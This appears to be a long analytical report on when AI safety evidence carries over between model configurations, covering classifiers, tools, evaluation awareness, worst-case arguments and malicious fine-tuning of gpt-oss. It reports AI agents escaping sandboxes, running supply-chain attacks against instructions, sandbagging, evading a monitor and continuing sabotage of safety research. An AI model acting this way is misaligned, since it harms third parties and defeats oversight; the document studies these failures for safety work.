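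Daybreak Blue doesn't remove every limit. Under it, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests. A safety argument for the vetted version could use that figure, but only for the kinds of request in that set.

Refusals can also hide ability in tests unrelated to hacking. Astra scored 48.44% when OpenAI asked it to find errors in laboratory procedures, and 63.46% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Both scores exceed OpenAI's 36.4% threshold for this test, so the adjustment didn't change the verdict, but it would have if the threshold had been 55%.

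### The Institute's test of Astra

AISI's best-known result on Astra comes from a test without classifiers. AISI put the model in simulations of difficult cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated all the tools, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside the exercise, and in particular whether it would complete a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people rely on.

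Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. These figures compare three models under one arrangement of safeguards. To measure what Astra's classifiers prevent, AISI would have had to repeat the runs with them on, and the resulting rate could be anything from 0% to about 29%. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, which is a reason to expect a low rate.

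The instructions made a large difference even with the same weights. OpenAI reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is well below the 29.2% that AISI published later, possibly because the versions of the test or the ways of counting an attack differed. A safety case that cites either figure should state the exact conditions.

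Astra asked for permission in 81% of runs but received only an automated reply. In 27% it sometimes went ahead anyway. A deployment where a person answers these requests might do better, depending on how carefully the person reads them.

### Safeguards that depend on the model

OpenAI's tests of its confirmation policy suggest caution in assuming that a safeguard that works on several models will work on the next. The policy is a set of instructions that tells a model when to stop and ask the user, for example before making a purchase. OpenAI ran four models through deliberately tricky office tasks, with and without the policy, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks.

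| Model | Without the policy | With the policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

The three older models look like good evidence that the policy removes more than half of the bad outcomes. If OpenAI had carried Sol's reduction over to Astra, it would have predicted

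3.4% × (8.0 ÷ 18.8) ≈ 1.4%

The real figure was about twice that. Astra was still the safest of the four, and it had less room to improve because it already avoided most of the mistakes. But the policy's effect depended on both the policy and the model, and three consistent results from one generation didn't predict the fourth.

Some safeguards are tied to the weights by design. OpenAI uses *activation classifiers*, which monitor the patterns inside a model as it produces an answer and pause the answer if the patterns look dangerous. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model. Classifiers that read only text depend less on the weights. If a customer fine-tunes the model, the evidence for an activation classifier becomes more doubtful than the evidence for a text classifier, even though both are separate from the weights.

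Coverage can also vary with the interface. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use for signs of misaligned behaviour and can pause a conversation automatically. For some requests through its Responses API, however, it can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation, because no lasting identifier connects the requests. It doesn't apply the monitor in its Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. "Astra with monitoring" is therefore at least two configurations, and a business customer may switch between them by changing a few lines of code.

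A developer can sometimes test a new safeguard on old records. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the activity from July's attack on Hugging Face through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, which was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident. Such a replay takes little effort and is a sensible first check, but it is an easy test to pass because the people who improved the system already knew which attack it had to catch.

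### Tools, budgets and agent software

A model's tools affect its abilities even when the weights and the task stay the same. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) measured this in *SWE-agent*, using real software bugs. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 11% of them with an ordinary command line and 18% with commands the researchers had designed for language models. The model is old, but the comparison suits this question because only the agent software changed. A safety case that cited 11% as the limit of the model's ability would have been wrong once someone wrote better commands.

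The computing budget has a similar effect. Evaluators normally cap how much computation an agent may use on a task, and AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap changed both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve. A claim that a model can't do something should therefore include the budget used in the test, because the test doesn't cover customers who give the agent a larger one.

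A model's behaviour with a tool may be harder to predict than its skill in using it. In July 2026, AISI gave agents live internet access during a cyber evaluation so that they could download software for the task. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

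Of the ten runs, nine were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5 (21%) and one was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates describe what happened that week but are a poor basis for a forecast, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them.

AISI had deliberately switched the internet on, so the agents didn't escape from anything. Its mistake was closer to Boeing's. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, then gave a stronger model the same access. It admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

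The limits of the exercise were also less clear to the agents than to the staff. According to OpenAI's account, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. AISI intended the agents to stay within the simulated range, but it didn't specifically tell them not to attack anyone else over the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes went out of scope even when they had everything they needed.

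### When the isolation was not what the testers thought

In other cases in 2026, the test environment itself differed from what the staff believed. Each result below relied on a false assumption about what the model could reach.

| Case | What the staff assumed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations, disclosed in July | An outside company's test environment had no connection to the internet | A misconfiguration had left it connected |
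| OpenAI's training run in September | The model had no route to the live internet | A DNS misconfiguration gave it one |
| AISI's network test, published in December | The models would start without access to protected internal services | A router misconfiguration let them reach those services from the start |

The first two incidents mainly concern containment. In Anthropic's, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, according to Help Net Security. In OpenAI's, Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Monitoring worked there after isolation had failed, which is the best argument for not resting a safety case on isolation alone.

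AISI's test on a simulated company network is more interesting for the reuse of evidence, because its router fault put nobody at risk and affected only what the result means. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all twelve attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all eleven of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But because of the fault, the models began from what AISI calls "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted by Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The result is therefore about an attacker who already has some access to the network. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

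Other features of the test limit where the result applies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had no security staff watching it, no cloud services and no real users, and that AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences for technical reasons. All of these differences could make a real company harder to attack. But better agent software, a larger budget or a human guide could make the models more successful. A developer can't adjust the result by adding up these effects, because nobody has measured them separately.

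Even without a fault, the choice of test environment can reverse a conclusion. OpenAI tested whether its models would cheat on very hard hacking tasks by attacking a tempting target planted in the surrounding test infrastructure. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra behaved much worse than Sol. Both tests switched off the cyber safeguards and looked at attacks outside the assigned task, but OpenAI's used a planted server and AISI's used a simulated internet full of strangers' software. The claim that Astra stays within its scope therefore held in OpenAI's test but not in AISI's.

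### Models that recognise tests

A test result is useful only if the model would behave in much the same way in real use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. It threatens every kind of reuse of safety evidence, because if a model behaves well only in tests, its test results don't apply to any deployment.

Astra's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before acting, often includes remarks that it may be in a test. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo also saw little misbehaviour. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour didn't provide substantial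 evidence either way.

Some arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose a model recognises a fraction a of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves at rate r in the rest, the tester observes

(1 − a) × r

If *a* is 50.6% and the observed rate is 0.17%, *r* would be about 0.34%, which is double the observed rate but still too small to be alarming. However, *a* counts only the tests that the model mentions recognising. If the model recognised 99% of the tests, including those where it didn't say so, *r* would be 17% and the tester would see the same results.

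Developers can make models less likely to notice that they are being tested by making tests more like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had two models, Astra and Sol, each produce a new final turn. The tests were still sometimes recognisable, as references to being evaluated appeared in 9.6% of Astra's turns and 2.8% of Sol's. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown signs of awareness. This small change suggests that awareness may distort a comparison between models less than it distorts an absolute result, as long as the awareness is visible.

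Disguising a test is also difficult because an agent can work out who is running it. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that the victims aren't real. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the 29.2% figure would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world.

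AISI's October study of Mythos 5 makes this excuse harder to accept, at least for that model. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier actions from the July incident and let it continue. They then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The rate of attacks didn't fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Mythos 5 often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. It never made the opposite mistake. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, which means a remark such as "this is probably a test" may be a justification for the attack rather than its cause.

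In a similar replay by Anthropic, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from a particular point in the transcript, and three other models did so in 0–13% (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Such replays could be a good way to compare deployments, because everything before the chosen point is identical. But they only show what a model does once it is in a bad situation, not how often it gets into one.

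### What to keep, check and repeat

The evidence supports different treatment for different test results, depending on what has changed.

| Change | Keep | Spot-check | Repeat in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Evidence about customer vetting, network isolation and stop controls | Dangerous capabilities, if the new data concerns an unrelated subject; classifiers that read text | Refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and alignment; classifiers that read the model's internal activity |
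| Safeguards | Tests of the same weights without safeguards | The safeguards that remain | End-to-end tests of the product, including attempts to get past its safeguards |
| Tools | Tests in which the model only answers questions | Refusals in ordinary conversation | Capability on long tasks, unauthorised actions, isolation and monitoring |

"Keep" applies only if the developer can identify the exact weights, instructions and settings that produced the old result. A change to the instructions should be treated as a change to a safeguard, because a clearer statement of scope cut Astra's attacks by a factor of 30. If a customer fine-tunes a model on hacking or virology, its dangerous capabilities move from the second column to the third.

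A small spot check can be enough to detect a large change. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2-7b-Chat gave fully harmful answers to 16.1% of harmful requests. By the same calculation that gave 299 test requests for a classifier with a 1% miss rate, 18 harmful requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer from a model that has deteriorated this much. Detecting a 5% failure rate with the same confidence takes 59 requests. Developers can afford a check of this size for every fine-tuned model on their platform, so they have little excuse for running no check, even where the full set of tests would cost too much.

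Passing a check of that size is much weaker evidence than failing it. If the model fails, the old safety argument no longer holds, and the developer should run the full tests or withhold the model. A model that passes could still fail on 1% of harmful requests, on a subject that the 59 requests didn't cover, or only when a trigger appears, as in Betley and colleagues' experiment. The developer might reasonably accept that risk for a writing assistant with no tools, but should run the full tests for an agent with access to a company's servers.

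## When can the worst configuration stand for the whole family?

A developer with hundreds of deployments can't run its full tests on all of them. It may instead pick the most dangerous one, test it thoroughly, and argue that if this one is safe enough, so are the rest. This is a *worst-case configuration argument*. If R(c) is the risk of configuration c, w is the worst configuration and T is the highest acceptable risk, the argument runs:

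R(c) ≤ R(w) for every permitted configuration c

R(w) ≤ T

therefore R(c) ≤ T for every permitted configuration c

The logic is sound, but the first line is a problem because it makes a claim about all the configurations that the developer hopes to avoid testing.

Habli and Kelly's example of aircraft thrust reversers is a simple case because engineers must meet the safety limit without relying on the optional interlock. An aircraft without the interlock is the worst case, and a sound argument for it also covers aircraft that have one.

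AI developers sometimes argue this way about entire models. When Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could dangerously speed up research in fields such as weapons development and AI, it relied on a bound "inherited from a more capable prior model" that it had already assessed. Anthropic had no such bound for Mythos 5, which was more capable than any model it had trained before, so it assessed Mythos 5 directly.

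### What has to be true

The argument has four premises:

1. The family is closed, meaning that nobody will run a configuration outside the permitted set.
2. "Worse" refers to a named hazard.
3. Switching an option to its riskier setting never lowers the risk, whatever the other settings are. This property is called *monotonicity*, and w has every option at its riskier setting.
4. The engineers tested w at full strength.

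The safety case has to specify the hazard because a configuration can be the worst for one hazard and the best for another. The interlock makes a thrust reverser less likely to deploy in flight, but an interlock that sticks could stop the reverser from working on landing, so the aircraft with the interlock is the worst case for that second hazard. R also has to reflect both how often a failure happens and how bad it is. Boeing analysed what it considered the worst sensor failure on the 737 MAX and overlooked the danger of a simpler one that was more likely.

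Testing a model at full strength is hard. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 on SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent tries to complete a harmful side task without being caught by a monitor model. When the monitor could read the agent's reasoning, Mythos 5 almost never succeeded, because it kept mentioning the side task. A better prompt, found by automated search, raised the success rate to 9.2%. Fine-tuning the model on examples of successful sabotage helped less. A safety case that took the near-zero figure as the worst case would have been wrong, and 9.2% may not be the maximum either.

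### Why "everything on" can miss the worst case

Suppose an AI agent has two options. Option A is a tool for running code, and option B makes the agent ask a person before it does anything irreversible. The invented figures below show the share of tasks that end in harm.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 2% | 1% |
| With A | 5% | 4% |

The developer's limit is harm in 4.5% of tasks. If the developer assumes that the version with the most options is the most dangerous, it tests only the agent with both tools, measures harm in 4% of tasks and approves the family. But the untested agent with only the code tool causes harm in 5% of tasks.

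An engineer can correct this mistake by first sorting the options into those that raise risk and those that lower it. The code tool raises risk by three percentage points and the confirmation step lowers it by one, whether or not the other is present. The worst version, w, therefore has the code tool and no confirmation step, and the engineer can find it without testing all four versions.

Sorting doesn't work if an option can raise or lower harm depending on which other options are present. Suppose B is web browsing instead. Added to the basic agent, browsing reduces harm from 2% of tasks to 1%, perhaps because the agent checks its facts. Added to an agent with the code tool, it raises harm from 5% to 7%, perhaps because the agent can now download a program and run it. An engineer who tried browsing only on the basic agent would class it as safe, leave it out of w and report a worst case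 of 5% instead of 7%.

A developer can't get round this by testing for monotonicity, at least not cheaply. With ten options, it would have to compare "on" with "off" for each option under all 512 settings of the other nine:

10 × 512 = 5,120 comparisons

These comparisons need results from all 1,024 configurations, and a developer that had those wouldn't need a worst-case argument. Without them, a developer has to argue for monotonicity from how each option works. A classifier that can only block answers is a good candidate, because in a single exchange it can remove a harmful answer but can't add one. The argument is weaker if a fallback model replaces the blocked answer, or if an agent responds to a block by trying another route.

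If the feature model forbids combining two risky tools in one deployment, no permitted configuration has every feature at its riskier setting. The developer can test two candidates, one for each tool, or build a version with both tools only for testing. That version is a valid w even though nobody will sell it, provided it is at least as dangerous as the permitted ones. AI developers do something similar when they test a helpful-only model that they don't intend to release.

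### OpenAI's search for the worst gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, so the family includes every version that somebody might make. Other developers had estimated the possible harm from such releases by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That rate is little help in estimating the harm from a version whose refusals an attacker has removed.

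Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build the most dangerous version themselves before OpenAI released the models. They call the method *malicious fine-tuning*. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a model as good from scratch. They worked on the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, in three steps:

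1. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks.
2. They trained a biology version to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. Some of this data consisted of laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find.
3. They trained a cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden answer. It could use a command line and a browser.

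The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the approximate human expert score of 20%. Testing only the released version would have been badly misleading. But the retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had trained it for that task.

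The cybersecurity training achieved little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. In simulated computer networks, every model tested, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained models with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both subjects. Their reasoning amounts to a worst-case argument with three links:

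R(any version an attacker makes) ≤ R(retrained gpt-oss) ≤ R(o3) < High

The middle link is reasonably strong. The biology model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and did worse on the other three. The two were about equal on average on a further set of tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. gpt-oss did not come out ahead in either cyber comparison.

The link on the left depends on whether OpenAI tried as hard as an attacker could. OpenAI used its best reinforcement-learning methods, which few attackers can match. The researchers also tried other ways to improve the cyber results, but none gained more than four percentage points. However, they acknowledge that their datasets were small, that their agent software was simple, and that an attacker might gain more by adding back dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out before the first phase of training.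 Nobody tried adding it back, but some evidence suggests it wouldn't help much. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, and the two did about equally well on biology once both had undergone anti-refusal training.

The link on the right is hard for an outsider to check. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them. The exact thresholds matter because o3 was close to them. It had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except the one on errors in protocols. If OpenAI had set the thresholds slightly lower, o3 would have been useless as a bound.

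OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR believes OpenAI at least partly addressed all six that METR considered urgent. For example, OpenAI corrected a version of the protocol test that had overestimated models' performance. But OpenAI limited the review to suggestions that staff could carry out in 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions didn't change.

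Wallace and colleagues also argue from *marginal risk*, the danger that gpt-oss adds to what attackers could already do with other open models. They found that it might add a little in biology, but they hadn't maliciously fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss adds. The weakness of this argument is that every developer can use it in turn. A long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can reach a High or Critical level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

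### Why open fine-tuning leaves the family open

OpenAI's result covers attackers with roughly the budget and methods OpenAI assumed. Its threat model excluded a case METR describes, in which a biology start-up heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own research and then publishes the new weights. The start-up means no harm, but it could spend more than the assumed attacker, and its version could be more dangerous than w.

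The limit also changes over time. OpenAI's team used o3 to write some of its training data, but someone retraining gpt-oss today can use a much stronger model, along with better agent software and training methods. The worst version anyone can make from the weights downloaded in August 2025 is probably more dangerous now, even though the weights themselves haven't changed. OpenAI can repeat the study with newer methods, but it can't take the weights back if the results are alarming.

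A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers is in a better position because it can limit the amount of training, keep its classifiers running and withdraw a customer's model. But it still can't identify the worst dataset in advance. Even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a list of forbidden subjects wouldn't exclude every dataset that does this.

### Which claims the Mythos 5 weapons tests support

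Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 in June 2026 used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts that even a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It concludes that the model falls short of CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". In the exercise that came closest to showing CB-2 capability, six biologists were each paired with an expert in using language models, and each pair designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist did better than every pair with one. The pairs worked for 16 hours on plans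 that graders thought would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Six pairs is a small sample, and other evidence conflicted with the result. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and reviewers found critical gaps in all five plans. Anthropic couldn't test in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would work.

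If the model can't replace rare experts even without safeguards, then Fable 5 probably can't either, since it has the same weights behind classifiers and falls back to a less capable model. The CB-2 finding therefore supports a claim about every deployment of these weights, with all the doubt that Anthropic attaches to the finding. The CB-1 finding only rules out the claim that every version is safe because the model lacks the ability. It doesn't show that every version gives dangerous help. Fable 5 may be safe because its classifiers work, but Anthropic has to argue for that separately.

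The version Anthropic tested may not have been the worst one. Most of the tests with human experts, and the automated CB-1 tests, used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of the model. The crop exercise and the automated CB-2 tests used the final Mythos 5. Anthropic expects the two to have similar dangerous capabilities but didn't compare them directly. It also used another model to search 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for signs of deliberate underperformance, and a researcher read the nine most suspicious. In six of them, the helpful-only model considered refusing but went ahead anyway. In two, its reasoning included an intention not to try too hard at the most harmful part of a biology task. The numbers are small, and Anthropic doubts that this affected its conclusions, but if the model holds back even occasionally, the tests don't quite measure the worst configuration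 at full strength.

Tools are a larger gap. Anthropic expects that better prompts and better software around the model could fix some of the faults its testers found, such as invented citations and forgotten constraints in long sessions. A research company might build such software for legitimate reasons. The CB-2 claim should therefore name the tools the testers had, because a deployment with better ones could be worse than w.

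A result below the threshold also didn't make the model acceptable for everyone. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers, and it added new biology classifiers to Fable 5 for that reason. Its decision about public release therefore used a stricter T than CB-2. Anthropic also says that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected capabilities, for example by stealing the weights, and no feature model would limit how a thief configured the system. In September, Anthropic reached the same two verdicts for Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty about CB-2.

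### Misuse and unintended action have different worst cases

To find the worst case for misuse, developers remove the model's refusals and classifiers. This may do little to reveal the worst case for harmful actions that nobody asked for. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5, without refusals, was more willing to help a bad user, but a short behavioural audit by Anthropic found that it largely kept the ordinary version's very low rates of misaligned action on its own initiative.

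For unintended action, the worst configuration is probably one with wide access, long tasks and little supervision, and it could easily be well protected against misuse. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists two ways a misaligned model could cause serious harm that it did not list for Mythos Preview, an earlier model that was not generally released. Because anyone can use Fable 5, it could undermine research at other AI companies or decisions inside major governments. Anthropic still considers the overall risk very low, but a safety case that used the restricted Mythos 5 as the worst case for every risk would have left out these two.

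Ranking models by capability doesn't settle the question either. The UK AI Security Institute gave several Claude models transcripts in which they had apparently already started to sabotage AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as only modestly more capable than Mythos Preview on autonomous tasks, so a sevenfold difference here wouldn't have been predictable from capability. The Institute points out that the models may never encounter this situation in real use, but the result is a good reason not to infer a bound on alignment from a bound on capability.

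Anthropic avoids that mistake in its assessment of Claude Opus 5. It notes that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and separately finds that Opus 5 has no new concerning alignment properties. The capability comparison shows only that Opus 5 is unlikely to be better at causing harm than Fable 5. The second finding is needed to address whether Opus 5 is more inclined to cause harm.

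### What the rule costs safer deployments

A worst-case argument can only justify approving a family as a whole. In the first invented example, the worst of the four agents causes harm in 5% of tasks and the limit is 4.5%, so the family fails even though the other three are safe enough. The developer could withhold all four, which would be wasteful, or write separate arguments for those three.

The developer could also change the feature model so that the code tool requires the confirmation step. This rule removes the 5% version, and the worst remaining version, at 4%, passes. OpenAI's requirement to monitor every internal deployment that uses tools works in the same way. Adding such a rule is often the best solution, because the developer loses only the configuration that caused the problem. Software has to enforce the rule, though, or somebody will eventually run the forbidden version.

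Developers can disadvantage users in a similar way when they treat everyone as the most dangerous person who might ask. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, which is why Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. This let the company release the model for other work, but a student with a question about cell division might have had to settle for an older model's answer. Trusted-access programmes reduce this problem for people who can prove who they are and what they work on, but most students can't.

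### Sampling when nobody knows the worst case

If a developer can't identify w, it can test a sample of configurations. For on/off options, *pairwise testing* chooses the sample so that every pair of options appears in all four combinations of settings. Ten options have 180 of these combinations, and six tests can cover them all. In the table, the letters A to J stand for the ten options.

| Test | Options switched on |
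|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

The first test turns every option off, which covers "both off" for every pair. Each option is then on in exactly three of the other five tests, and no two options have the same three. Each option in a pair is therefore on at least once while the other is off. Any two options are also on together at least once, because two sets of three tests chosen from five must overlap. There are only ten ways to choose three tests from five, so this method handles at most ten options.

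Pairwise testing takes six tests instead of 1,024, and they would include both combinations that caused trouble in the invented examples: the code tool without a confirmation step, and the code tool with browsing. The tests might still not expose the problem, because another option could hide it. They can also miss a failure that needs three options at once. In the table, for example, A, F and J are never all on together. A developer can cover every combination of three settings with more tests. Ministry of Testing's *Software testers unite* gives a set of 11 that does this for five options, which have 32 configurations in total.

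For ordinary software, engineers have evidence about how many variables they need to test in combination. Kuhn, of the US standards agency NIST, reports in *Our Research Program* that he and his colleagues examined thousands of failure reports and found that all or nearly all the failures involved interactions among no more than six variables. This result is encouraging for the routing and permissions around an AI model, which are ordinary software, but it may not hold for the model's behaviour, where a failure can depend on the exact wording of a long conversation. Instructions and fine-tuning data also aren't on/off options, so a developer would first have to reduce them to a short list of examples, and the pairwise guarantee would apply only to that list.

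Another difference from ordinary software is that a single pass tells a developer little about an AI agent, which may fail once in a thousand attempts. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that a configuration fails less than 0.1% of the time. The calculation is the same as for the classifier with a 1% miss rate:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 2,995

So each configuration needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700. The cheapest total depends on how many configurations the developer tests:

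| Configurations tested | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| One suspected worst case | 2,995 |
| Six from a pairwise set | 17,970 |
| All 1,024 | 3,066,880 |

Running three million trials may be practical if each is a short question that a program can grade, but not if each takes an agent several hours and a person has to read the result.

Running 3,000 trials in total, with a configuration chosen at random for each, would save money but put an upper limit only on the average failure rate. If one of the 1,024 configurations failed every time and the rest never failed, the average would be 1 ÷ 1,024, or just under 0.098%. The family would meet a target of 0.1%, even though the customer with the broken configuration would have an agent that never worked safely.

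All these trial counts assume the attempts are independent and resemble real use. Attackers who adapt break that assumption, as they do for a classifier's contract, and so does a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Running another 3,000 trials of the same kind wouldn't solve either problem.

A developer that can run 18,000 trials could divide them among six configurations and show that each fails less than 0.1% of the time, but this wouldn't directly test the other 1,018. It could instead run them all on one suspected worst case and show that this configuration fails less than about 0.017% of the time. The concentrated test is much better if the developer has good reasons to think that risk rises with every option in w, because the result then covers the whole family. If the developer is only guessing, it should test the six first, because the results may show that the suspected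 configuration isn't the worst.

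## Can a customer build on an AI developer's safety case?

RobotCorp is an imaginary company whose robots work beside people in car factories and biology labs. Its chief executive wants the engineers to write robot software with an AI coding agent that runs on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp already has a safety case for code that people write, so its safety team only has to address the dangers the agent adds.

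For *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent 12 weeks playing the parts of RobotCorp's safety experts and decision-makers. They mainly wanted to test a method for checking whether people understand the safety cases they approve. But they began as many real customers would, by trying to reuse an argument the developer had already published.

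### Google DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the argument in 2025. It concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A six-person team that included Barrett and Bloomfield reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm in a given deployment even if it was misaligned. DeepMind supports this with two claims:

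1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth (the ability to act without its overseers noticing) and basic situational awareness (knowing its own circumstances and being able to use that knowledge).
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If H stands for severe harm, S for stealth and A for situational awareness, the reasoning is

H ⇒ (S and A)

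not (S and A)

therefore not H

The evidence for the second claim comes from five stealth tests and eleven tests of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to do something forbidden and then hide the traces. The reviewers found that nine of the eleven awareness tests checked the same thing, whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, and that only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to DeepMind's claim. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model fails at these particular tasks, but weak evidence that it lacks the two abilities in real use.

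The first claim is more worrying for a customer. DeepMind set the bar at *top* human-level stealth by analogy with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need to match those people's stealth to succeed. DeepMind offered no data for this, and it acknowledged that an AI might act faster than its overseers or receive less scrutiny than a person.

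The reviewers add two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a bad software deployment sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes. Both show that ordinary checks, which DeepMind's analogy relies on, can let a single disastrous change through. But both were accidents, so they don't quite prove that a saboteur could succeed without stealth.

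The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to make a deployment decision or meant it as research. They held it to the stricter standard for deployment decisions, which is harsh if it was only research, but praised it as unusually explicit. RobotCorp has to apply the stricter standard either way because its robots will work next to people.

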